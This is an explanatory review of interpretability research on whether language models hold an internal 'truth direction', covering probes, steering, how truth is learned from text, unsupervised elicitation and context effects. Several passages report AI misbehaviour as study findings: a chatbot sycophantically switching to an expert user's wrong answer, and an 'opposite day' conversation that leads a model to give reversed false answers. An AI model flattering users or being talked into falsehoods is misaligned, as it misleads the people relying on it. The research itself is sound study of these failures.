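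They then trained probes on statements together with their opposites. In the two larger Llama 2 models, which have 13 and 70 billion weights, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were more than 95 percent accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. In the 13-billion-weight model, true and false statements separated in one direction for "larger" and in the opposite direction for "smaller", like the positive and negated sentences in the toy example. In the 70-billion-weight model, they separated in the same direction for both.

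Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes had detected probable text instead of truth. In simple sentences about cities, true statements tend to be more probable than false ones, but adding "not" tends to reverse this. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest Llama 2 model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, though this ending makes the sentence false. Across the negated city statements, truth and text probability had a correlation of −0.63. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish probable from improbable endings in text that stated no facts. These probes did worse than chance on statements where truth and probability conflicted, while probes trained on true and false statements transferred well.

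Marks and Tegmark's steering results separate truth from probability less clearly. They pushed activations along a direction and measured how far the model's verdict on a Spanish translation moved, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a false statement gets the same verdict as a true one. In the 13-billion-weight model, the direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85 for moving false statements toward "true" and 0.97 for moving true statements toward "false". The direction for probable text scored 0.70 and 0.54. That is a strong effect for a direction that classifies truth badly, and they could not explain it, though they noted that truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 for these translations.

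### From one city to a count of six

If a model had one marker for truth, a probe for that marker should work on any statement whose truth the model has determined. Poulis and colleagues tested this on the 32-layer model Llama 3.1 8B, using statements that take more and more steps to check.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | Paris is in France |
| One fact with "not" | Paris is not in Australia |
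| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| Counting two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille |
| Counting five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund |
| Counting six cities in two countries | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston |
| One, two or three operations | 37 + 15 = 52 |

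From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on single facts was almost perfect on other single facts. But in layers 4 to 10 its AUROC on negated facts was close to 0, so it labelled nearly all of them the wrong way round. In the middle layers, a probe trained the same way worked on both kinds of statement.

To explain the change, Poulis and colleagues compared two directions. The general direction separates true sentences from false ones, whether or not they contain "not". The second separates sentences by whether they would be true if any "not" were deleted. At layer 7, the second direction accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, and the general one for about 10 percent. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33 percent, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more. In the toy example, this is like the activation for "Paris is not in Italy" changing from (1,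 −3) to (3, −1). If all four activations changed in the same way, a probe fitted to the two sentences without "not" would also classify the other two correctly.

The early layers therefore match cities with countries, and later layers take account of "not". We would expect this if the model works out the truth of a sentence in stages. But it doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because their probes failed even on activations from the last nine of LLaMA 30b's 60 layers. The difference could come from the older model, the more complicated probe, or the mix of statements in the training data.

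Counting was a more lasting problem. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about the longer lists, but in a different direction. Poulis and colleagues found that the difficulty starts at three cities. With two, the model can check whether both are in the country without counting. Arithmetic was similar, in that true and false single sums became separable only in later layers, and a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

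These failures are partly failures of calculation. A model can't mark (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 as true by the end of the sentence if it hasn't finished the calculation. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the model's own answers, and they tested models with at most 9 billion weights, which are small by current standards. Where the model had evidently done the calculation, a probe trained on one subject also worked on a very different one. At layer 25, a probe trained only on single sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the one-fact, negated and two-fact statements about cities.

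The direction also depends on what the model is about to do. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact and "Answer:" after it, the truth direction shifted almost at right angles to the original, but it stayed close to the original when they left out "Answer:". A model may therefore store its judgment of whether a sentence is true in one direction and prepare to state that judgment in another.

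### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how far a truth direction extends beyond ordinary facts. They used five kinds of truth to train probes on Llama 3.3, a chatbot with 70 billion weights.

| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
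| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a = c |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong |

Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of statement and did well on the other four. For instance, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

The probes failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues asked the chatbot multiple-choice science questions, then asked them again with a made-up biography of an expert who favored a particular option. When the expert's option differed from the chatbot's first answer, the chatbot sometimes switched to it. The researchers paired each switch with a run in which the same expert favored the chatbot's first answer and the chatbot kept it. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth barely distinguished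 the switched answers from the kept ones, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The probes also failed when a prompt told the chatbot to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a general truth direction exists and that training on one kind of statement fails to find it. A toy example suggests that the result can be explained without a general direction. Suppose factual statements have activations (1, 0) when true and (−1, 0) when false, and answers to the expert have activations (0, 1) when honest and (0, −1) when sycophantic. A probe trained on the factual statements learns the direction (1, 0) and does no better than chance on sycophancy. A probe trained on both learns (1, 1) and classifies everything correctly, even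 though the model has two separate markers and no general one.

Ying and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their steering results. They extracted shared directions that worked across all the datasets, removed them from the activations, and found further directions that worked on one dataset but were close to chance on the others. They then steered an 8-billion-weight Llama model along these directions while it answered 1,024 factual questions. They measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. On average, steering along the dataset-specific directions raised this ratio by about 5 percent, and steering along the shared direction lowered it by about 7 percent.

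Both effects are small. The shared direction also partly reflects sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The result still counts against the idea that the model uses one general truth marker when it recalls a fact. Marks and Tegmark found much stronger effects, but on a different task, in which the model labeled a statement in its prompt as true or false.

### Frodo and the boiling point of water

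"Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" shares a marker with statements about the boiling point of water, which may seem to undermine the idea that the marker tracks truth about the world. Everything there is to know about Frodo comes from text, but water boils regardless of what anyone writes about it. A marker shared by both looks like a record of what established texts say.

A good reply is that "Frodo carried the Ring" is, in ordinary speech, short for "In Tolkien's novel, Frodo carried the Ring". That longer claim is true because of what the novel contains, and the novel really exists. Someone who got the claim wrong in a quiz would have made a mistake about the book. On this reading, the marker indicates whether a claim is correct about its subject, which is sometimes a story.

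The reply works only if the model represents which claims are about stories. Ying and colleagues introduced the fictional statements with the request "Please tell me a fact", which didn't mention fiction. "Peter Pan can fly" still received the same kind of mark as "Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes". The shared marker therefore doesn't distinguish a claim about a play from one about people, and that information would have to come from elsewhere in the activations. Ying and colleagues did find directions that separate true from false for fiction but not for other kinds of statement, so the activations treat the two kinds of truth at least partly differently.

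A more direct test would use sentences that are right within a story and wrong outside it. "Sherlock Holmes lived in London" is fine as a remark about the stories, but "The 1891 census recorded Sherlock Holmes" is false even if it fits with them. If the marker dropped for the census sentence but not for the other, it would be tracking what each claim is about. The ethical statements make the shared marker look even broader. Most people would agree with "This is not wrong" when it is said of honest testimony, but philosophers disagree about whether any fact makes it true. A marker for "the right thing to say here" would cover all five kinds of statement.

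### Typos, Yoda and the wording of a sentence

If the marker tracks truth, it shouldn't depend much on how a statement is worded. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, rewrote true and false statements in ways that mostly preserved their meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated the statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, as in "In France, the city of Paris is". They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity,

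exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁) )

where N is the number of tokens and P is the probability that the model gives to each token uᵢ after the ones before it. Ordinary sentences have low perplexity and garbled ones have high perplexity.

In Llama 3.1 8B, probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original versions of Azaria and Mitchell's statements, but scores fell on rewritten versions with higher perplexity. Haller and colleagues found similar declines in most of the ten models they tested. The decline was steepest in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and almost absent in Gemma-3 4B. Because they trained a new probe for each rewritten set, the decline shows that the activations themselves separated true from false less well, not that probes failed to transfer from clean sentences to messy ones. The decline was about as steep for questions that the model answered correctly in their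 original form.

Haller and colleagues conclude that the representation of truth depends on superficial resemblance to the training text. Their evidence also fits a milder conclusion, because a typo in "Toulouse" can remove the one word that settles whether a sentence is true, and a machine translation can change what a sentence means. People who know where Toulouse is would also make more mistakes with such sentences. The Yoda sentences are stronger evidence for the authors' conclusion, because every word is intact and a person can easily follow them. Negation, however, did not worsen the performance of the more complex of their two probes when they retrained it on the negated statements. This suggests that earlier failures with "not" came from what the probes had learned, and that the activations contained enough information to classify negated statements correctly.

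The wording of a statement may also give away the answer, so a probe could succeed even if all it got from the model was a copy of the sentence. In October 2026, Garg tested this in *How High Is 0.6* by training simple classifiers on counts of short runs of letters and words, without a language model. These classifiers were close to chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, but they were 97 to 99 percent accurate on the number comparisons, since a statement that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true. Probes trained and tested on those comparisons therefore reveal little about the model.

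Transfer between datasets is much harder to explain by wording.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording alone | Probe, 13 billion weights | Probe, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not" | Spanish translations with "not" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities without "not" | Cities with "not" | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
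| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

These figures are accuracies, so 0.50 is chance. In the first two tests, the probes were almost perfect even though the wording of the training statements was no help. In the last two, where the probes had seen only one kind of statement, they often did worse than chance. The same method does undercut some other claims about what models represent. Garg found that the spelling of New York City place names predicts their coordinates with an R² of 0.33, close to the 0.36 that Gurnee and Tegmark obtained from the largest Llama 2 model.

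Garg's classifiers learned only from the training statements, so they had no data showing that "Paris" often appears near "France". The test therefore rules out clues in the phrasing, but not associations the model learned in pre-training. A model that stored such associations and reversed them after "not" would get the negated translations right. This explanation works less well for probes that learned from number comparisons and then succeeded on Spanish words, because the words that usually occur together can't be used to separate true "larger than" statements from false ones.

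Garg's results are compatible with those of Haller and colleagues. Unusual wording can make it harder for a model to work out whether a statement is true, even if the marker records more than wording once the model has worked it out.

### What the marker could be tracking

Truth usually coincides with other properties that a model could mark instead, and it takes unusual statements to pull them apart.

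| Statement | True? | Probable text? | Widely endorsed? | Expected by the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is not in Italy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| People use a tenth of their brains | No | Yes | Yes, by many people | Often |
| A wrong answer that an expert user has just proposed | No | Yes, after that prompt | No | Yes |

There is good evidence that truth probes detect more than how probable a text is. Probes trained on probability do worse than chance on many negated statements, while well-trained truth probes are almost perfect on some of the same statements. This evidence comes from the middle and later layers of fairly large models. In early layers, the best-separated property is closer to whether a city and a country go together.

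It is harder to rule out that the probes track the expected answer. In the sycophancy test, the expert had proposed both the answer that the chatbot switched to and the answer that it kept. A marker for what the user expected would treat the two alike and give an AUROC of 0.5, while a marker for truth would score near 1, at least on questions that the chatbot had first answered correctly. The probes scored about 0.55, and Ying and colleagues got much the same result using only the questions first answered correctly, which fits a marker for the expected answer better. But a chatbot that takes an expert's word as evidence might really have changed its verdict, and then a marker for its own best judgment would also score about 0.5. The test with the dishonest speaker doesn't settle the matter either. Under the scoring that Ying and colleagues used, a marker for literal truth would have scored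 near 0 and a marker for the expected answer near 1, but the probes again scored about 0.55.

Post-training seems to contribute to the failure on sycophancy. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth (all but the ethical) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers before post-training and 0.62 after it, under the same settings.

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from what people commonly believe. Questions that invite common misconceptions can separate the two to some extent. TruthfulQA, one of the datasets Haller and colleagues used, consists of such questions, and probes trained on it did well above chance, with an AUROC of at least 0.75, so the activations contain some information that distinguishes right answers from popular wrong ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know*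 (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. If so, a model that had thoroughly learned a myth would mark it the same way it marks a fact.

None of these tests separates truth from what well-informed people endorse. Researchers can label a statement true only if someone has already found out that it is, and the training text repeats such findings about cities, chromosomes and boiling points many times. To distinguish the two, researchers would need claims that the best-informed sources got wrong when the model was trained and that someone has since corrected.

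## How could text alone teach a model to tell true from false?

Training text rarely labels its statements as true or false, and next-word prediction rewards a model for reproducing a false sentence as much as a true one. Yet probes find directions in models' activations that separate true statements from false ones. To explain this, Ravfogel and colleagues propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. A writer who claims that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that recognizes the first claim as false can therefore predict the second better, even if nobody rewards it for spotting falsehoods.

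### What one bit is worth

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out the benefit for artificial passages of four tokens: a subject x, its attribute y, then a second subject x′ and attribute y′. The subject might be "the capital of France" and the attribute "Paris". Each subject has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, a passage is truthful and both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both attributes are random picks from a set A.

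Suppose a network has memorized every correct attribute and has to predict y′. If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do is to give the correct attribute the probability

P(y′ = g(x′)) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A|

and each wrong attribute the probability (1 − ρ)/|A|, where |A| is the number of attributes. If it knows whether the passage is truthful, it can predict y′ with certainty in truthful passages, at no cost. In the others it has to spread its probability evenly, which costs log₂|A| bits. Its average loss is then (1 − ρ) log₂|A|. As the number of attributes grows, the difference between the two losses approaches

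H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

With many attributes, y′ itself almost always reveals whether the passage was truthful. A network that didn't already know this therefore has to predict both whether the passage is truthful and which attribute appears, while a network that knew only has to predict the attribute. For example, with 1,024 attributes and ρ = 0.5, the average loss is about 5.99 bits without this knowledge and 5 bits with it.

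The saving is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5, where the kind of passage is hardest to guess. It falls to about 0.72 bits at ρ = 0.8 and about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. The network only has to check the first pair to get this saving, since "Paris" would rarely follow "the capital of France" by chance.

### Expected and observed attributes

The network in the study has a single layer. Before predicting y′, it adds together contributions from x and y. In a simplified version, the subject contributes a positive amount for the attribute that belongs with it and a negative amount for itself. The attribute contributes a positive amount for the subject that it belongs with and a negative amount for itself. If all these amounts are equal, a correct pair cancels out. (In the table, a country's name stands for "the capital of" that country.)

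| First pair | From the subject | From the attribute | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | Paris − France | France − Paris | 0 |
| France, Rome | Paris − France | Italy − Rome | Paris − France + Italy − Rome |

The wrong pair, "France, Rome", leaves four terms behind, which make the activation longer. The network then normalizes the activation by dividing it by its length. Suppose the second subject is Japan, each leftover term has size 1, and the rest of the activation, which includes a push towards "Tokyo", has length 2. After "France, Paris" the total length is 2. After "France, Rome" it is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8, so normalization weakens the push towards "Tokyo" by about 30 percent. The leftover push towards "Paris" also competes with it. The network therefore gives "Tokyo" a higher probability when the first pair is correct.

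Normalization also produces the truth direction. Each activation includes a fixed component that marks the token's position in the passage. Normalization divides the activation by its length, so this component shrinks more when the activation is longer, and a linear probe can measure the component's size. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalization, no linear probe in this simplified network could separate true from false pairs at the first attribute.

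### Facts first, truth later

A full version of the network, trained on 512 subjects with ρ = 0.99, learned in two phases. Within 1,000 batches, it had memorized the pairs and predicted the correct attribute with near certainty in every passage, including the random ones. The truth direction appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches, after roughly a million passages. At about the same time, the network began to assign less probability to the memorized attribute when the first pair in a passage was wrong.

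This order makes sense, because a network can't detect that "Rome" is wrong until it has learned "Paris". A higher ρ delayed the second phase. It still occurred at ρ = 0.999, but not at ρ = 1, where none of the training passages were false.

The phases overlapped in Pythia-6.9B, a language model trained on ordinary text, whose developers published copies saved during training. Between steps 3,000 and 20,000, the share of test facts it completed correctly rose from 24 to 66 percent, while the AUROC of a probe for whether the preceding statements were true rose from 0.59 to 0.75. By the end of training, at step 143,000, the figures were 88 percent and 0.83. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalization produced the truth direction in Pythia, as it had in their small network, so the direction may well arise differently in large models.

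### Do falsehoods cluster in real text?

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for evidence that falsehoods tend to appear together outside artificial passages, using a collection of texts in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1 percent of the event mentions they counted were "certain-false". Two mentions from the same article were both certain-false 0.09 percent of the time, about twice the 0.044 percent expected by chance. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the texts as news articles, but the collection, which *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced, consists of Wikipedia documents.

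A bigger problem is that "certain-false" describes events that didn't happen according to the text, rather than false claims. For *MAVEN-FACT*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) told annotators to judge each event only from the text. In "The army did not attack the city," the attack is certain-false, but the sentence may be true. The count therefore shows that some articles mention more failed plans and cancelled events than others, which is not evidence that false claims cluster. The effect is also small. One certain-false mention raises the chance that another mention in the article is certain-false from about 2 to about 4 percent, whereas one wrong pair in the artificial passages makes it almost certain that another pair is wrong.

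The behavior of pretrained models supports the hypothesis better. Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama 3 8B complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Steering along the truth direction made the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences. A model that had learned that falsehoods come in groups would be expected to behave this way. But language models also tend to continue any pattern in their input, including two wrong answers in a row, so the experiment doesn't show how the model acquired this behavior.

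### Reliable and unreliable authors

If true statements tend to appear together in text, the most likely reason is that some authors are more reliable than others. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that a model groups the sources of its training text by shared features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. Reliable sources then form a single type of author, a "truthful persona". A health agency and an encyclopedia may have few topics in common, but the model can learn to expect accuracy from both. The truth co-occurrence hypothesis is a simpler version of this idea because it doesn't require reliable authors to write differently from unreliable ones.

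Joshi and colleagues tested the idea with made-up arithmetic. Each operator had a true and a false interpretation, so combining 3 and 2 might give 5 under one and 1 under the other. In one set of training data, some of the simulated authors who wrote the equations were usually right about every operator and others were usually wrong. A small network trained on this data predicted that a reliable author would be right about an operator that author had not used in the training data. In another set, each author was right about a different selection of operators. This data still included true answers for every operator, but the network now predicted that the most reliable of the new authors would get the unfamiliar one wrong. The network therefore needed training data that contained true answers and also something to connect the authors who gave them.

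They also fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chatbot, on true answers to some of the questions in TruthfulQA. On questions about unrelated facts, its share of true answers rose from 39 to 74 percent according to an automatic judge, and from 32 to 58 percent according to human judges. Fine-tuning on false answers instead lowered the automatic judge's figure from 39 to 10 percent. The training answers contained nothing that would help with the test questions, so the model had probably changed the kind of author it was imitating.

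Some of the improvement may come from the model learning to answer "no", because many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption. On a second collection of misconceptions, the same fine-tuning raised the share of true answers only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers had a clearer effect, reducing that share to 31 percent.

### When the error outnumbers the correction

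In the artificial passages, an attribute is correct only because it usually follows its subject. Ravfogel and colleagues accept that "true" in their setting means "frequent". If a network of this kind were trained mostly on text that repeated the myth that people use 10 percent of their brains, it would store 10 percent as the correct attribute, and a passage with the right figure would make it less confident in predicting the text that followed.

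A model that keeps track of authors could do better than one that relies only on how often a claim appears. Suppose that careless writers produce 80 of every 100 passages about the myth that people use only 10 percent of their brains, and careful writers produce the other 20. Careless writers repeat the myth 95 percent of the time, and careful writers correct it 95 percent of the time. Then 77 passages would repeat the myth and 23 would correct it, so a model relying on frequency alone would favor the myth by more than three to one.

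Now suppose a passage opens with three statements on other subjects that the model has already learned are right, and that careful writers are twice as likely as careless ones to get each of them right. The odds that the writer is careful rise from 1 to 4 to 8 to 4, which is a probability of 2/3. The probability of the correction becomes

2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.05 = 0.65

The model now predicts the correction, though the myth appeared three times as often in its training text. An internal marker for "what careful writers say" would label the correction as true. This works only if careful writers are right about most of what the model has already learned and have found this particular mistake.

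It also matters whether the errors are consistent with one another. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small networks on math problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score was the probability a network gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one the error-writing program could have produced. A network that matched the training frequencies would score 50 percent.

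| Errors in the training text | Correct solution's share | Share expected from frequency |
|---|---|---|
| One random error per correct solution | 59% | 50% |
| One error per correct solution, always from the same false rule | 49% | 50% |
| Four random errors per correct solution | 36% | 20% |

These figures are for networks with 86 million weights, and smaller ones showed no preference for the correct solution on the same problems. Even networks with up to 3 billion weights preferred the correct solution to random errors in only about 55 to 57 percent of comparisons. So scattered errors are at some disadvantage against the truth, but a consistent error generally isn't. In other runs, where a single false rule outnumbered the correct solutions by three to two, the network preferred the false solution in 72 percent of comparisons, and at four to one, in 90 percent. One false rule of a different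 design was at a disadvantage, for reasons Krestnikov could not identify. The myth about the brain is a consistent error, because nearly everyone who repeats it gives the same figure, so this effect would do little to help a correction.

Some text also labels particular claims as false, and Joshi and colleagues suggest that a model could learn from fact-checking websites that do this. A simple count of how often each version of a claim appears would treat "It is a myth that people use only 10 percent of their brains" as another appearance of the myth, even though it labels the myth as false.

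### Labels that predict one another

A false claim may also fit badly with the rest of what a model has learned, even if the claim itself is common. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested how far this kind of fit can go. Their method, internal coherence maximization, gives a pretrained model a set of unlabelled claims and searches for the assignment of "true" and "false" that has the highest score on

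U = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − I

Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and P is the probability the model gives to that label, given the other claims and their labels. I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both being labelled true, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

The search starts by labeling about eight claims at random. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, so that the search doesn't get stuck. Finally, the researchers train the model on the resulting labels.

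Avoiding contradictions doesn't always settle which labels are right. For example, we can label either "Reply A is better than reply B" or "Reply B is better than reply A" true and the other false without contradiction. The search can still favor the right labels because the model has learned from its training text what people usually mean by "better". The earlier method of Burns and colleagues did not use this kind of knowledge to decide which end of its direction meant "true".

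The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 models on new examples, in percent.

| Task | Trained on reference labels | Trained on the method's labels | Burns and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a math problem correct? | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |

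The reference labels were the benchmarks' own correct answers for the first two tasks and single human judgments, which the method beat, for the third. The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant to widespread errors, because its questions invite popular misconceptions. The same pretrained model had scored only about 60 percent when asked directly. It had evidently learned enough to separate the right answers from the popular wrong ones, and coherence was enough to get it to do so. But informed people had already corrected those misconceptions in print, so the model could have succeeded by recognizing what such people say.

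Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched an assistant trained with human labels, but it scored lower on math and coding. The method did no better than guessing when they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because nothing in what the model had learned about good poems favors the sun.

The two parts of the score, mutual prediction and consistency, may not matter equally. Wen and colleagues credit mutual prediction with most of their success, but without the consistency check their method nearly always gave every comparison of replies the same label. In the LessWrong discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, someone who had replicated the work reported that consistency seemed to be a much larger factor.

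### Other things that cohere

Properties other than truth can also make labels predict one another. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of probe, along with a method that resembles Wen and colleagues' but uses less computation, on political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. In this method, a model repeatedly labels claims using its own earlier labels as examples. The prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but the labels from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

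Other distractions had similar effects. When a prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a math problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. The methods were also about as confident in their verdicts on political values as on math. Canavan and colleagues ran the first two tests on a model with only 8 billion weights, and accuracy might be more prominent in a larger model. Even so, a person without correct labels would not have noticed that the methods had sorted the statements by party.

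*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* explains why such methods can work at all. In that paper, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define the coherence of a set of answers as their joint log-probability under the model:

log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

Wen and colleagues' score is similar, but it predicts each label from all the others, not just the earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues argue that the probabilities a pretrained model learned from text already provide the missing supervision. They prove that, when coherence supplements a few correct labels, the guarantee on accuracy is strongest if those probabilities match the process that generated the data as closely as possible. Accuracy in the proof means agreement with that process, so if the process is people writing down what they believe, a perfectly accurate model would share their mistakes.

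Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, warn that such techniques may fail where consistent and prominent human beliefs are wrong. For about thirty years, biology textbooks said that humans have 48 chromosomes. Careful writers repeated the figure, and it fitted with everything else in the textbooks. A model trained on the text available in 1950 would very probably have labelled "Humans have 46 chromosomes" as false, whether it judged claims by how often they appeared, how reliable their authors were or how well they fitted with other claims. Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan corrected the number in 1956, after they found a better way to spread out the chromosomes under a microscope and counted them again.

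## Does a model's inner verdict on a fact change with the conversation?

A conversation should change some of a model's verdicts but not others. "It is raining" is true in some places and false in others, so a model should judge it differently once a user has written that she is standing in a downpour in Paris. "Sound travels through a vacuum" is false no matter where or how often anyone says it. A truth direction would therefore misjudge the statement about rain if it never responded to context, and would eventually misjudge the one about sound if it always followed the context.

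Many sentences fall between these two. A claim about a user's brother should become more credible when the user makes it, because the model has no better source. The answer to "Do you have a body?" depends on whether "you" means the chatbot or the detective it is playing. A changed verdict is therefore an error only if the sentence still means the same thing and the conversation gave no good reason for the change.

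### Adding a premise

The smallest change of context is one extra statement. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, gave Llama 2 and OLMo models school science questions with a proposed answer, and put relevant premises before the answer. One question asks whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. The premises state that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter. Each line ends by calling its statement "correct" or "incorrect", and the probe reads the activation at that word. Its estimate for a proposed answer is

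p = ½(1 + p⁺ − p⁻)

where p⁺ is the probe's output when the line calls the answer correct, and p⁻ is its output when the line calls it incorrect.

In the Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, a probe trained without premises averaged 0.78 for answers that the premises supported and 0.24 for answers that they contradicted. When the same premises were labeled incorrect in the prompt, the averages were 0.59 and 0.41. A sensible reader would respond similarly, since New York's winter includes December even when that premise is labeled incorrect.

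Irrelevant text also shifted the probe's estimates. When Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters, the estimates shifted about as much, in one direction or the other, as they had with the real premises. Unrelated premises had nearly as large an effect. Probes trained on text with premises did better, but random characters still shifted their estimates about half as much as a real premise did. A small movement along a truth direction is therefore weak evidence that the model has taken in new information.

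The model uses its verdict on a premise when assessing answers that follow from it. When the researchers pushed the premise's activations towards "false" in the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model, the estimate for those answers fell by up to about 10 percentage points. Post-training seems to make models more likely to accept earlier text as true. In the later layers of the post-trained version of OLMo, the estimates depended more on whether the prompt had called a premise correct.

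Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far context turns the truth direction itself. For each statement, they told a model to write one completion supporting it and another refuting it. They then subtracted the activation just before the false completion from the activation just before the true one. If v₀ is this difference without context and v₁ is the difference with a relevant passage in the prompt, the angle between them is

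θ = arccos( v₀ · v₁ / (|v₀| |v₁|) )

An angle of 0 degrees means the passage did not change the direction, 90 degrees means the directions with and without the passage are unrelated, and 180 degrees means the direction reversed. In four models with 3 to 12 billion weights, the angle was close to 90 degrees in early layers and fell sharply in the middle ones. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training turned the direction further than passages that agreed with it. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, contradicting passages turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than random text did. Because the prompts told the model which side to argue, the angle may partly reflect how the model prepares to write, not only its verdict on the statement.

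### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied whole conversations with Gemma 3 27B, a Google chatbot with 27 billion weights. They wrote yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", supplied each possible answer in turn, and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No" in the model's reply. They fitted a linear probe to tell right answers from wrong ones, then computed a margin over a set of questions:

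margin = Σ [ φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻) ]

φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, a⁺ is the right answer to question q, and a⁻ is the wrong one. Suppose the probe gives "No" a score of 3 and "Yes" a score of −2 for the question about sound. That question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores change to −1 and 2, it subtracts 3. A negative margin means the probe rates the wrong answers as truer.

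The researchers put a short exchange before the questions in which a user declares that it is opposite day and the model gives two reversed answers, including that the Earth is larger than the sun. The margin on other science questions turned negative. A probe for ethical and unethical answers also flipped, and both results held for another model, Qwen3 14B.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned to detect the reply that counts as correct behavior, which in an ordinary chat is also the true reply. (Ying and colleagues' probes had the same ambiguity when a prompt told a chatbot to play a dishonest person.) Lampinen's team therefore retrained the probe on ordinary and opposite-day versions of the questions together, so that it had to treat "No" as the true answer to the question about sound in both versions.

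They then applied the retrained probe to two longer conversations. One, from an earlier published study, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Gemma had not produced either conversation, but the researchers replayed the scripts as though it had. In both, the margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but turned negative for questions on the topic under discussion. The model's own answers also changed, and the table gives the percentage it got right.

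| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
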